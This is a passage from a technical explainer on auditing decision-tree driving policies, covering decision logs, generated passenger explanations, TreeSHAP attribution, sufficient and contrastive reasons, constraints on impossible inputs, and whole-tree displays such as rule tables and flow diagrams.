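- The log needs the feature values exactly as the tree received them. If the closing speed was 5.04 m/s and the log rounds it to 5.0, a car with a 20 m gap braked but the recomputed trace doesn't lead to BRAKE.
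- Each value needs a unit. A closing speed of 18 km/h is 5 m/s, which fails split 2, but an investigator who reads it as 18 m/s will send it to leaf 1.
- The log needs the time of each measurement and of the decision. In the closed-loop example, the action changed from KEEP SPEED to BRAKE within a second, so a clock error of one second can pair an action with the wrong inputs.
- The log must identify the tree version, preferably by the hash of its file. With a gap of 28 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the example tree brakes, but a version whose first threshold is 26 m keeps its speed.

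The log should also include the action, as a check on the recomputed trace. The log takes little space. For the example tree, three feature values, a timestamp and an action fit in about 33 bytes. At ten decisions a second, that comes to 1.2 megabytes an hour, plus one version number per drive.

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) cites a recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory that developers store key data streams from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza objects that the recommendation does not specify how detailed the explanations must be or what each component must supply. The thesis proposes a module that collects time-stamped data from perception, planning and control, so that an investigator can request all explanations for a chosen period. The module is still a concept, and Omeiza leaves evaluating its practicality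 to later work.

### Live displays and generated sentences

Paleja and colleagues displayed traces live in their demonstration with 14 small robot cars on a figure-of-eight track. An ICCT controlled one of the cars. Beside the video, a diagram of the tree highlighted the active splits and branches, with labels for the speeds and positions of the numbered cars. The demonstration shows that a live display is feasible, but the researchers did not use it to measure what viewers understood. The active path through the tree can change several times a second, so an auditor will probably learn more from a recording that can be paused.

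Passengers are more likely to get a sentence. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, in *Towards Accountability*, proposed generating explanations from trees and compared four kinds with 101 participants. For state A, the example tree could supply all four:

| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| What? | The car is braking. |
| Why? | The car is braking because the gap is under 30 m and the closing speed is over 5 m/s. |
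| Why not change left? | The closing speed is over 5 m/s. |
| What if the closing speed were 5 m/s? | The car would change left. |

The study's own "what if" captions instead described the outcome of another action, such as what would happen if the car drove on. The example tree can't be used to write such captions because it contains no predictions of what follows an action.

Each participant viewed 24 driving scenes as image sequences captioned with one kind of explanation, then took a 30-question quiz without captions. Omeiza reports average scores of 20.2 for "why not", 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if", where guessing would give 7.5. The researchers wrote the captions by hand from a template. The "what" and "what if" captions left out the road rules that parts of the quiz tested, which could account for their low scores. But this omission doesn't explain why the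 "why not" group did significantly better than the "why" group in scenes with emergency vehicles, where the template gave both kinds of caption the same content.

The explanations people rated highest were not the ones that helped them most. The "why" group rated its explanations 3.83 out of 5, and the "why not" group rated its explanations 3.34. Trust in autonomous vehicles mostly fell during the study regardless of which captions people read, perhaps because some scenes showed collisions and near misses.

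### From London traffic to a sentence

Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, generated such sentences automatically. They recorded a driving instructor commenting aloud while driving through London. The instructor usually named an observation first and then a plan, and mentioned only the most relevant of several observations. The researchers labeled 2,755 video frames with what was happening in each lane, the traffic light, the car's current action and its next planned one.

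They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the current action. To explain a prediction, their program picks, from the trees that voted for the winning action, the one whose path shares the most features with the others. It merges repeated tests on that path, as above. A scoring method called TreeSHAP ranks the remaining conditions, and the program keeps the top one and any others that score at least about half as much. It turns these into a sentence such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is the car itself. For "what if" questions, a related algorithm finds where the path to a different action branches off and reverses the test there.

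The forest predicted 75% of test frames correctly. Since the researchers split the frames at random, near-identical neighbouring frames could end up in both the training and the test data, so accuracy on a new drive may be lower. Twenty licensed drivers judged explanations for 12 short videos. On average, 14 of them rated an explanation of a stop as fully correct, compared with 2.3 for a lane change to the right.

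One of the errors shows the limits of a trace. The car was changing to the right lane, but the forest predicted that it would go straight, and the program explained that the light was green, "so ego moves straight". That explanation may have traced the forest accurately, but it did not match what the car was doing. A human was driving, and the trees only imitated the driver's choices. Omeiza therefore calls these explanations approximate.

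A later experiment put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Errors in the simulated car's perception made them feel less safe and more anxious, especially when the explanations exposed the errors. A manufacturer could reassure passengers by making the explanations vaguer, but an auditor needs to see the errors.

### Dividing a decision among features

A trace does not show how much each feature contributed to the decision. Several methods score these contributions by dividing a quantity among the features. For states A and B, a natural choice is the increase in the share of BRAKE states, from 0.15 in the full log (150 of 1,000 states) to 1 at leaf 1. The scores must then add up to 0.85.

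The simplest method follows the state's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in the log's share of BRAKE at the splits that test it. Split 1 leads to a group of 400 states, of which 100 are BRAKE, so the share rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the gap gets +0.10. Split 2 raises the share from 0.25 to 1, so the closing speed gets +0.75. States A and B follow the same path, so they get the same scores. The scores depend on the order in which this tree tests the features.

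TreeSHAP removes part of this dependence on order. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected share of BRAKE, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. When a split tests a feature not yet revealed, the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of logged states that took each one.

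| Known features | Expected share of BRAKE, state A | Expected share of BRAKE, state B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gap ahead | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Closing speed | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row separates the two states. A closing speed of 9 m/s leads to BRAKE on both sides of split 1. A closing speed of 6 m/s leads to BRAKE only on the near side, which 400 of the 1,000 logged states took. The left-lane gap scores zero, since split 3 only decides between two actions that are not BRAKE. With $v$ for the values in the table, the score of the gap is

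$$\phi_{\text{gap}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{gap}) - v(\text{none})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{speed})\right]$$

In state A this is half of 0.10 plus half of 0, or 0.05. In state B it is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.60, or 0.35. The closing speed gets the rest, 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B.

TreeSHAP thus shows a difference that the trace does not. A closing speed of 9 m/s is enough to make the car brake, while at 6 m/s it brakes only because the gap is also short. But the gap still gets a score of 0.05 in state A, where the car would brake at any gap, so a positive score does not mean that the action depended on the feature. Finding the conditions that the action did depend on requires a separate computation.

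The scores also depend on which states are in the log. If the developer added 1,000 states from leaf 5, the starting share would fall to 0.075 and the gap's credit along the path would rise from 0.10 to 0.175, even though the tree and the state being explained would be the same.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP also treats the feature at a split as independent of the others, a weakness that *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls the path dependency problem. In state B, it assumed that 40% of cars closing at 6 m/s are within 30 m of the vehicle ahead because 40% of all logged states are. The alternative, interventional TreeSHAP, inserts the known values into each logged state and runs the tree. The two versions agree when the features are independent, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), but *Local Additive Feature Attribution*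 (2026) warns that they differ whenever features are correlated.

The interventional version can't be computed from leaf counts alone. Suppose 250 of the 550 states in leaf 5 have a closing speed between 5 and 8 m/s. With the gap set to 20 m, the tree would brake in those 250 states as well as the 150 where it already does, so the expected share of braking when the gap is known is 0.40 instead of 0.25.

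| Method | Gap, A | Closing speed, A | Gap, B | Closing speed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit along the path | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.125 | 0.725 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. A report that gives such scores should therefore name the method, the version and the log. Readers can't reliably infer the version from the default setting, because the original TreeSHAP was path-dependent, but by 2023 the software used the interventional version by default.

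Omeiza compared credit along the path with TreeSHAP on the London data. Sentences built with TreeSHAP were closer to the human-written reference explanations for all four actions. Their similarity score was 0.615 against 0.236 for driving on, but only 0.605 against 0.587 for stopping. The score is based on shared words and phrases. It shows which method selected reasons more like those of the human annotators, but is little evidence of which method better describes the tree.

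### Common misreadings

The first split need not be the main cause of a decision. In state A, it tests the gap, which made no difference to the action. The order of the splits is partly a matter of layout. An engineer could rebuild the example tree to test first whether the closing speed is over 8 m/s, and brake if it is, then whether it is over 5 m/s, and only then the gap and the left lane. The rebuilt tree would take the same action in every state, but the trace for state A would shrink to a single test, a closing speed over 8 m/s, which would get the full credit of 0.85.

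Even path-dependent TreeSHAP scores change with the tree's layout. With the 250 states assumed above, the gap's score in state A rises from 0.05 to 0.125 in the rebuilt tree. The interventional scores stay the same because they depend only on the tree's outputs and the log. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which two trees make identical predictions but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same feature a positive score in one and a negative score in the other.

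A related fault of older importance measures is that they can rate a feature as less important in a tree where it has a larger effect. In an example from *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), the feature "cough" has a larger effect in the second of two trees, but all three standard methods of the time rate it lower there. TreeSHAP was designed to avoid this inconsistency.

Another mistake is to ignore how close a value is to its threshold. The closing speed is 4 m/s above the threshold in state A but only 1 m/s above it in state B. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, these margins are eight and two standard deviations, so an ordinary error could have changed the action in B. The scores don't measure this margin either. With a gap of 20 m, the path-dependent TreeSHAP score for closing speed is 0.50 at both 5.1 m/s and 7.9 m/s, then 0.80 at 8.1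 m/s.

An explanation should show each measured value next to its bound, along with the likely measurement error. A program can also check thresholds that are not on the path. Paleja and colleagues describe a method that computes the bounds of every leaf and then how far each feature lies outside them. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of splits times the number of features.

Comparing traces from different versions of a tree causes a third kind of error. Suppose retraining moves the first threshold from 30 m to 26 m. State B still leads to BRAKE, but its trace now includes the condition "gap under 26 m". Someone comparing the two traces might conclude that the car assessed this situation differently, although only its behaviour at gaps between 26 m and 30 m has changed. The rebuilt tree shows the reverse problem, since its trace for state A is new but its behaviour is unchanged.

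Suzuki proposes ways to measure such changes. One counts the features that appear in only one of the two explanations and divides by the total number of features. For state A and the rebuilt tree, the gap has disappeared from the explanation, so the result is 1/3. Another divides the shift in each bound by the feature's standard deviation and averages over all lower and upper bounds. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 m, the move from 30 m to 26 m gives 4/20 for one bound and the other five give zero, so the average is 0.033.

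Suzuki also modified CART to penalise these changes while it grows the new tree. The penalty covers only examples that the old tree got right, so it does not directly protect explanations of the old tree's mistakes. In tests on ten general datasets, none of them about driving, the method changed explanations less than ordinary retraining did. For a spam filter, for example, the average squared change in the bounds fell from 4.17 to 2.35. With a weak penalty the new trees were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but a stronger penalty removed some of the improvement from the new data.

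Suzuki has not yet tested whether more stable explanations help people in practice. Such explanations could make an update to a driving policy easier to review, but a retrained tree that corrects a dangerous threshold ought to produce different traces. To compare two versions of a tree, an auditor should run the same logged states through both and list the states where the action changed before looking at how the bounds moved.

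## Finding which conditions in a trace matter

States A and B have the same trace, but the car would brake at any gap in state A and only at a short gap in state B. Attribution scores express this difference as numbers that can vary with the log used to compute them. A logical analysis uses only the tree to identify which conditions mattered.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the action, with no feature to spare. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call it an abductive explanation. Let $v$ be the input to explain and $\pi(x)$ the action that the policy takes for an input $x$. A set of features $X$ guarantees the action if

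$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \pi(x) = \pi(v).$$

This means that every input that matches $v$ on the features in $X$ leads to the same action as $v$. $X$ is a sufficient reason if it meets this condition and would no longer meet it if any one feature were removed.

In state A, the closing speed of 9 m/s is enough to guarantee BRAKE. The car reaches leaf 1 if the gap is under 30 m and leaf 4 otherwise, and both leaves contain BRAKE. In state B, neither feature alone is enough to guarantee the decision. With a closing speed of 6 m/s, the car would keep its speed if the gap were 35 m. With a gap of 20 m, it would change left or keep its speed if the closing speed were 3 m/s. The sufficient reason for B therefore contains both the closing speed and the gap.

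State C (29 m, 5 m/s, 10 m) should worry an auditor more. Its trace has three conditions: a gap under 30 m, a closing speed of at most 5 m/s and a left-lane gap of at most 25 m. The last two alone guarantee KEEP SPEED, because a longer gap ahead would lead to leaf 5, which has the same action. Even if the vehicle ahead were only 2 m away, the car would keep its speed and hit it 0.4 seconds later. Someone reading "gap under 30 m" in the trace could assume that the tree handles short gaps more cautiously.

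### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the action if their values were different, again with no feature to spare. A set $Y$ can change the action if

$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \pi(x) \neq \pi(v).$$

To find these sets, a program checks every leaf with a different action and lists the features whose current values block the path to it. In state B, only the gap blocks the path to leaf 5, so a longer gap would be enough to change the action. The closing speed and the left-lane gap both block the path to leaf 3, but the closing speed alone blocks the path to leaf 2, so the program discards the larger set for leaf 3.

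A fourth state, D, has a 40 m gap ahead, a closing speed of 4 m/s and a left-lane gap of 10 m. It reaches leaf 5, where the car keeps its speed. In the table, "gap" means the gap ahead, "speed" means the closing speed and "left" means the left-lane gap.

| State | Features that block each leaf with another action | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaf 2: speed; leaf 3: speed, left; leaf 5: gap, speed | {speed} | {speed} |
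| B | Leaf 2: speed; leaf 3: speed, left; leaf 5: gap | {speed}, {gap} | {gap, speed} |
| C | Leaf 1: speed; leaf 2: left; leaf 4: gap, speed | {speed}, {left} | {speed, left} |
| D | Leaf 1: gap, speed; leaf 2: gap, left; leaf 4: speed | {speed}, {gap, left} | {gap, speed}, {speed, left} |

In each row, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If the two had no feature in common, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation would change the action while every feature in the reason kept its value. This is impossible, because a sufficient reason guarantees the action as long as its features keep their values.

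Conversely, the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets of features that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. This relationship, called duality, lets a program compute either list from the other. Programs usually start with the contrastive explanations, because a tree has at most one for each leaf with a different action, while the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

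A contrastive explanation lists the features that could change the decision, but not the values they would need. In states A and B, the closing speed would have to fall to 5 m/s for the car to change to the left lane. If the gap in state B grew to 30 m, the car would keep its speed instead. An incident report should include these values and the resulting actions.

### Reasons for one input and reasons for a path

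By definition, the reason for state A guarantees BRAKE only at a closing speed of exactly 9 m/s. Izza and colleagues therefore also define reasons for a path, which use the path's ranges instead of exact values. For leaf 1, the ranges are a gap under 30 m and a closing speed over 5 m/s. The reason must include both, because a closing speed over 5 m/s could be 6 m/s, which doesn't guarantee BRAKE by itself. This path reason guarantees BRAKE for every input that reaches leaf 1, including state A, but it is longer than necessary for state A.

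A developer can compute the path reasons once, before the car drives. In the example tree, the paths to leaves 3 and 4, which together cover 200 of the 1,000 logged states, do not need their conditions on the gap ahead. For leaf 4, a closing speed over 8 m/s is enough. The other three paths need all their conditions.

In state D, one of the two sufficient reasons includes the left-lane gap, although no test on the path to leaf 5 uses that feature. The reason is still correct, because with a full left lane and a closing speed of 4 m/s the car would keep its speed at any gap. Izza and colleagues prefer reasons that contain only features from the path, since other reasons do little to explain why inputs on that path get their action. An investigator may want both reasons, because a developer who gives only one could choose the more flattering one.

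The most useful statement for state A is that the car brakes at any closing speed over 8 m/s, whatever the gap. This statement lies between the exact value and the range on the path. Izza and colleagues leave widening ranges beyond the path's limits to future work, but for a single feature a program can test the values on either side of each threshold.

### Dropping one feature at a time

A sufficient reason takes little computation to find:

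1. Start with all the features fixed at their current values. For a reason limited to the path, start with only the features on the path.
2. Drop one feature, which means letting it take any value.
3. Search the tree for a path to another action that the remaining features do not block.
4. If there is such a path, put the feature back. If every path to another action is still blocked, leave the feature out.
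5. Do the same for each remaining feature.

In state A, the closing speed still blocks leaves 2, 3 and 5 without the gap condition, so the gap stays out. The left-lane gap also stays out. Dropping the closing speed opens the path to leaf 2, so the closing speed goes back in. In state B, dropping the gap opens the path to leaf 5, so the gap goes back in as well.

One pass through the features is enough. Dropping more features can open paths but never block them, so a feature that had to be restored early on will still be necessary at the end. Each search visits every node at most once, so the total work grows with the number of nodes times the number of features. The example tree has nine nodes and three features, so it needs at most 27 visits.

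The order in which a program drops conditions can affect which ones remain. In state D, dropping the gap first leaves the closing speed and the left-lane gap, while dropping the left-lane gap first leaves the gap and the closing speed.

### Why the smallest reason is harder to find

In state D both orders give a reason with two features, but in other trees one order can give a longer reason than another. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) describes a tree with four features and an input for which three paths to the other answer are blocked. Either feature 1 or feature 2 is enough to block the first path, either feature 1 or feature 4 is enough to block the second, and only feature 3 blocks the third. If the program drops feature 1 first, it must keep all of features 2, 3 and 4, even though features 1 and 3 would have been enough.

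Guaranteeing the smallest reason requires comparing combinations of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, cites a proof by Barceló and colleagues that this problem is NP-hard even for decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) contrasts it with finding a reason from which no feature can be removed, which a simple algorithm can do in polynomial time.

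For many driving trees, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. The lane-keeping policies described earlier had 12 inputs, so a program can try all 4,096 combinations. With 60 inputs, there would be about $10^{18}$ combinations.

For decision trees, finding a reason that fixes the action in, say, 95% of cases is harder than finding one that always fixes it. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, even finding such a reason that cannot be shortened is intractable, unless P = NP. Kozachinskiy shows, under a slightly stronger assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell a tree with a very small and nearly perfect reason from one in which even a poor reason needs almost all the features.

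Dropping features one at a time fails here because adding a feature to a partial reason can make it worse. In the log, 15% of all states lead to BRAKE, but only 8% of those with a gap of 30 m or more do. For a state at leaf 4, adding the gap to an empty reason therefore lowers the share of matching states that lead to BRAKE.

### How much longer a path can be than its reason

A path can be longer than the sufficient reason for its decision by any factor. Izza and colleagues prove this with a rule that is true if at least one of $m$ yes-or-no features is true. In a car, the features might be $m$ hazard warnings, any one of which makes the car brake. Whatever order the tree tests them in, a "yes" leads to BRAKE and a "no" leads to the next warning, so the tree reaches the last warning only after testing all the others. If only the last warning is on, the trace lists all $m$ warnings, but the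 sufficient reason contains just that one, so the trace is $m$ times as long as the reason.

To see how common unnecessary conditions are, the researchers grew trees from 67 public datasets with two tools, Interpretable AI and ITI. Interpretable AI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. ITI produced deeper trees, even with pruning. On average, 32.1% of paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees included at least one feature not needed in the reason. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively.

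Even a tree optimised for size can have paths with unnecessary features. In four published trees from tools that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of paths had at least one. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, one path tested five squares when two were enough.

Some long paths have much shorter reasons. In an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset, one path had 40 tests, but its reasons contained only five or six features. Part of such a reduction comes from merging repeated tests of the same feature, as in the previous section. For example, a tree for census data had a path of 16 tests with a reason of five features, but the dataset has only 12 features, so at least four of the tests were repeats.

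The two papers by Izza and colleagues list no results for driving policies. Two of the five paths in the example tree have unnecessary conditions, but that tree is too small and artificial to show how common such paths are in driving trees. An auditor should therefore run the check on the driving tree itself rather than assume that a third or half of its paths have unnecessary conditions.

The check is fast. On a laptop, removing unnecessary features took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, with a maximum of 5.4 seconds. For the census tree, which had 509 nodes, finding one reason took about 7 milliseconds on average and at most 38. A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so on similar hardware it could log a reason with every decision.

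### Are such trees interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude from these results that if interpretability means short explanations, then "decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable". They also give the best argument against this conclusion, that a program can find an exact reason for any decision with very little computation.

The conclusion is fair as a warning about reading traces unaided. The trace for state C doesn't show that the gap ahead was irrelevant. To discover that, a reader has to look at leaf 5, in a different part of the tree, and few people would manage this in a tree with hundreds of leaves.

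This is too strong as a general claim about trees. Unnecessary conditions are still true, and a trace that contains them still guarantees the action. More than half of the paths from either tool had no unnecessary features. The theorem shows that very long paths are unavoidable for certain rules, but it doesn't show that most driving policies resemble those rules.

Decision trees also have an advantage over other models because their explanations take little computation. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that for classifiers in general, even checking whether a set of features guarantees the answer is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a tree, an auditor can check a proposed reason by going through each path to a different action and finding a feature in the reason that blocks it. In the example tree, that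 means looking at three leaves, or four if the action is CHANGE LEFT.

But a reason that is easy to compute may still be long. In a tree with 9,969 nodes, one path of 42 tests had reasons of 10 to 14 features. These reasons are exact, and none of their conditions can be removed, but a person would struggle to keep one in mind.

### Physically impossible inputs

Both definitions cover every combination of feature values, including ones that can never occur on a road. This problem is worst when one feature is computed from others, such as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

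Suppose a developer adds this feature to the example tree and replaces leaf 5 with a split that makes the car brake if the time to collision is under 3 seconds and keep its speed otherwise. No input can reach the new BRAKE branch. The path to the split requires a gap of at least 30 m and a closing speed of at most 8 m/s, so the time to collision is at least 3.75 seconds.

In state E, the gap is 42 m, the closing speed is 7 m/s, the left-lane gap is 40 m and the time to collision is 6 seconds, and the car keeps its speed. If we treat all combinations of values as possible, one contrastive explanation is that the car would have braked if the time to collision had been 2 seconds and everything else had stayed the same. That situation can't occur, because the gap and closing speed determine the time to collision. The sufficient reason is also too long, because it must include the time to collision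 to rule out a branch that no real input can reach.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, correct both definitions with a constraint $\varphi(x)$, which is true only for possible inputs. A set $X$ now guarantees the action if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\varphi(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \pi(x) = \pi(v),$$

and a set $Y$ can change it if

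$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \varphi(x) \wedge \pi(x) \neq \pi(v).$$

For state E, the constraint is that the time to collision equals the gap divided by the closing speed:

| Inputs considered | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | {gap, speed, time to collision} | {gap}, {speed}, {time to collision} |
| Possible combinations only | any two of the three | any two of the three |

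Any two of the three values determine the third, so the sufficient reason needs one fewer feature. This also means that no value can change by itself, so the contrastive explanations include one more feature. For example, if the gap falls to 21 m at the same closing speed, the time to collision falls to 3 seconds, and the car brakes at leaf 1.

Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Every sufficient reason found without the constraints contains one that is sufficient with them, and every contrastive explanation found with the constraints contains one found without them. The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations also still holds. In tests on the same kind of census data, adding the constraints cut the average size of the smallest sufficient reasons for a model made of many trees from 5.02 features to 2.84, and raised that of the smallest contrastive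 explanations from 1.10 to 2.13. The researchers tested three types of model, but not single decision trees.

Constraints can also create reasons that are correct but irrelevant to how the policy decides. The following driving example is adapted from an abstract one by Cooper and Amgoud. Suppose a policy brakes only if the vehicle ahead is braking, and that vehicle's brake lights are always on when it brakes. If the vehicle ahead is not braking and its lights are off, the car keeps its speed. Under the constraint, "the brake lights are off" is a sufficient reason for keeping speed, although the policy never uses the lights.

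Cooper and Amgoud compare reasons by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies, and remove a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. "Not braking" covers every case of "lights off" and also cases in which the lights are on for another reason, so only "not braking" remains. This comparison makes explanations much harder to compute. Using only a sample of inputs makes the computation easier, but the explanations may then be inconsistent with one another.

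According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), explaining a tree under constraints still takes only polynomial time if the constraints are if-then rules. One such rule for the modified tree is that if the gap is at least 30 m and the closing speed is at most 8 m/s, the time to collision is at least 3 seconds. This rule removes the time to collision from the reason for state E. But it corrects only part of the problem, because it still allows a contrastive explanation in which the gap falls to 21 m while the time to collision stays at 6 seconds.

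The same survey describes obtaining the constraints as a major difficulty. Yu and colleagues extracted theirs from training data, keeping only rules that had no exceptions in that data, and the rules were on average over 99% accurate on new data. For a car, the exceptions may be the dangerous cases. If the example log had contained none of the 50 states in leaf 4, a program could have inferred that the closing speed never exceeds 8 m/s when the gap is 30 m or more. The reason for state D would then shrink to "the gap is 40 m", although the car brakes at that gap when the closing speed is 9 m/s.

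An auditor should therefore accept constraints that follow from physics or from the way the software computes a feature, and treat rules learned from a log as assumptions. Yu and colleagues also provide a procedure for finding the rules that a shortened reason depends on. It removes the rules one at a time and puts a rule back only if the reason no longer guarantees the action without it. The auditor can then check each remaining rule separately.

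## Drawing and summarising the whole tree

Traces and reasons explain one decision or one path. To learn how the car drives in general, an auditor can use a drawing or table of the whole tree. This is shorter than a trace for every logged state, which for the example tree would mean 1,000 traces, only five of them distinct. It also contains facts that the traces do not.

If no decision in the log reached a branch, that branch has no traces. Suppose the car drives for a week in light traffic and never reaches leaf 4. Every trace to leaf 5 includes the condition "closing speed is at most 8 m/s", so a reader can tell that something changes above 8 m/s, but not that the car brakes there. CART puts at least one training example in every leaf, so empty branches occur mainly when an auditor runs a different log through the tree or when a person wrote the tree by hand.

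Traces also separate related tests. The example tree tests the closing speed in two places, with a threshold of 5 m/s for short gaps and 8 m/s for long ones, and no trace contains both. Combining leaves 1 and 4 gives the full condition for braking. The car always brakes when the closing speed is above 8 m/s, never at 5 m/s or less, and between those speeds only if the gap is under 30 m.

### A rule table grouped by action

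A rule table has one row per leaf. Sorting the rows by action puts every condition for braking in one place:

| Action | Rule | Leaf | Share of logged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | Gap ahead under 30 m, closing speed over 5 m/s | 1 | 10% |
| BRAKE | Gap ahead 30 m or more, closing speed over 8 m/s | 4 | 5% |
| CHANGE LEFT | Gap ahead under 30 m, closing speed 5 m/s or less, left-lane gap over 25 m | 2 | 15% |
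| KEEP SPEED | Gap ahead under 30 m, closing speed 5 m/s or less, left-lane gap 25 m or less | 3 | 15% |
| KEEP SPEED | Gap ahead 30 m or more, closing speed 8 m/s or less | 5 | 55% |

The auditor could shorten two of these rules, because leaves 3 and 4 do not need their conditions on the gap ahead. The shorter rules are correct but overlap. State A, with a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 9 m/s, would match both BRAKE rules, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. It is safer to count states with the full rules and show the short ones beside them.

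*RuleMatrix* (2018) turns such a table into a graphic with one row per rule and one column per feature. Each cell shows the allowed range as a small symbol that expands when clicked. The display was designed to explain other models through rules, so it also shows how often each rule agrees with the original model and where that model makes errors.

Rule tables become unwieldy as the tree grows. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) note in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* that a similar matrix quickly runs out of room, leaving rows too small to read. At 50 rows a page, the table for a tree with 1,000 leaves fills 20 pages. Showing only the most common rules would save space but hide unusual behaviour. *RuleExplorer* (2024), a tool for models made of many trees, keeps both common and anomalous rules, because the anomalous ones may point to flaws in the model.

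Rules from several trees can also contradict each other. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents displays for finding such conflicts. The rules of a single tree cannot conflict because its regions do not overlap, but they can still be bad rules for driving.

### Diagrams, flows and maps

The table does not show the order of the tests. An indented list does, and any text editor can display it. Here the number on each line is the count of logged states that reach it:

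```
Gap ahead under 30 m?                     1,000
  yes: Closing speed over 5 m/s?            400
    yes: BRAKE (leaf 1)                     100
    no:  Left-lane gap over 25 m?           300
      yes: CHANGE LEFT (leaf 2)             150
      no:  KEEP SPEED (leaf 3)              150
  no:  Closing speed over 8 m/s?            600
    yes: BRAKE (leaf 4)                      50
    no:  KEEP SPEED (leaf 5)                550
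```

Van den Elzen and van Wijk (2011) point out in *BaobabView* that when a tree is deep, it is hard to see from such a list which nodes are on the same level or how many leaves there are. Both are easier to see in a node-and-link diagram, which draws nodes as boxes and branches as lines. Streeb, Metz and colleagues (2021) surveyed decision-tree displays for 16 tasks in *Task-based Visual Interactive Modeling* and found that node-and-link diagrams were ubiquitous outside tools for developing classifiers. The usual weakness of these diagrams is that a branch taken by 550 states looks the same as one taken by 50.

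BaobabView corrects this by making each link as wide as its share of the data. If the full dataset is drawn 100 mm wide at the top of the example tree, the link to leaf 5 is 55 mm wide and the link to leaf 4 is 5 mm wide. Coloured bands within each link show the correct answers, so a band of the wrong colour entering a leaf reveals errors. Van den Elzen and van Wijk used the display to explore a medical tree of 154 nodes and see which types of tumour the tree separated easily and which it confused. Users can also load another dataset into the same tree, which would let an auditor compare a log from dry roads with one from rain. Three experts liked the tool, but the researchers did not run a formal user study.

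The flow diagram emphasises the wrong branches for a safety audit. A branch taken by one state in 10,000 would be 0.01 mm wide, and BaobabView's pruning layout moves small branches to the side because they probably fit noise. In a car, such a branch may trigger the emergency stop. A minimum branch width and a printed count of states would keep it visible.

Icicle plots and treemaps use areas instead of lines to show the tree. In an icicle plot, each node is a rectangle above its children, and its width is proportional to its share of the data. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, a leaf with one state in 10,000 would be a tenth of a pixel wide. A treemap nests the rectangles inside one another and shows each node's share by area, so the same leaf gets 100 pixels, or 10 by 10, in a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel square. However, readers can't easily follow a path through the tests in a treemap.

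A region map shows what a tree does without drawing the tree itself. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) includes such maps for a simulated vehicle on a straight road, with position on one axis and speed on the other. The tree has up to 200 leaves, each shown as a coloured rectangle.

The example tree has three features, but a flat map can show only two. One option is to draw a slice, which fixes the third feature at a chosen value. With the left-lane gap fixed at 10 m, the map has only two areas, BRAKE and KEEP SPEED. The boundary between them is at a closing speed of 5 m/s for gaps under 30 m and 8 m/s for longer gaps. With the left-lane gap at 40 m, a CHANGE LEFT rectangle appears in the corner with short gaps and low closing speeds.

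The other option is a projection, which averages over the third feature. If the average is weighted by logged states, that corner would be half CHANGE LEFT and half KEEP SPEED, which the car never does. The number of maps also grows quickly with the number of features. A policy with 12 features has 66 pairs, and each slice depends on the values chosen for the other ten.

| Display | What it makes visible | Where it fails |
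|---|---|---|
| Rule table | All conditions for one action | About 20 pages at 1,000 leaves |
| Indented list | Every test, in order | Levels are hard to compare in deep trees |
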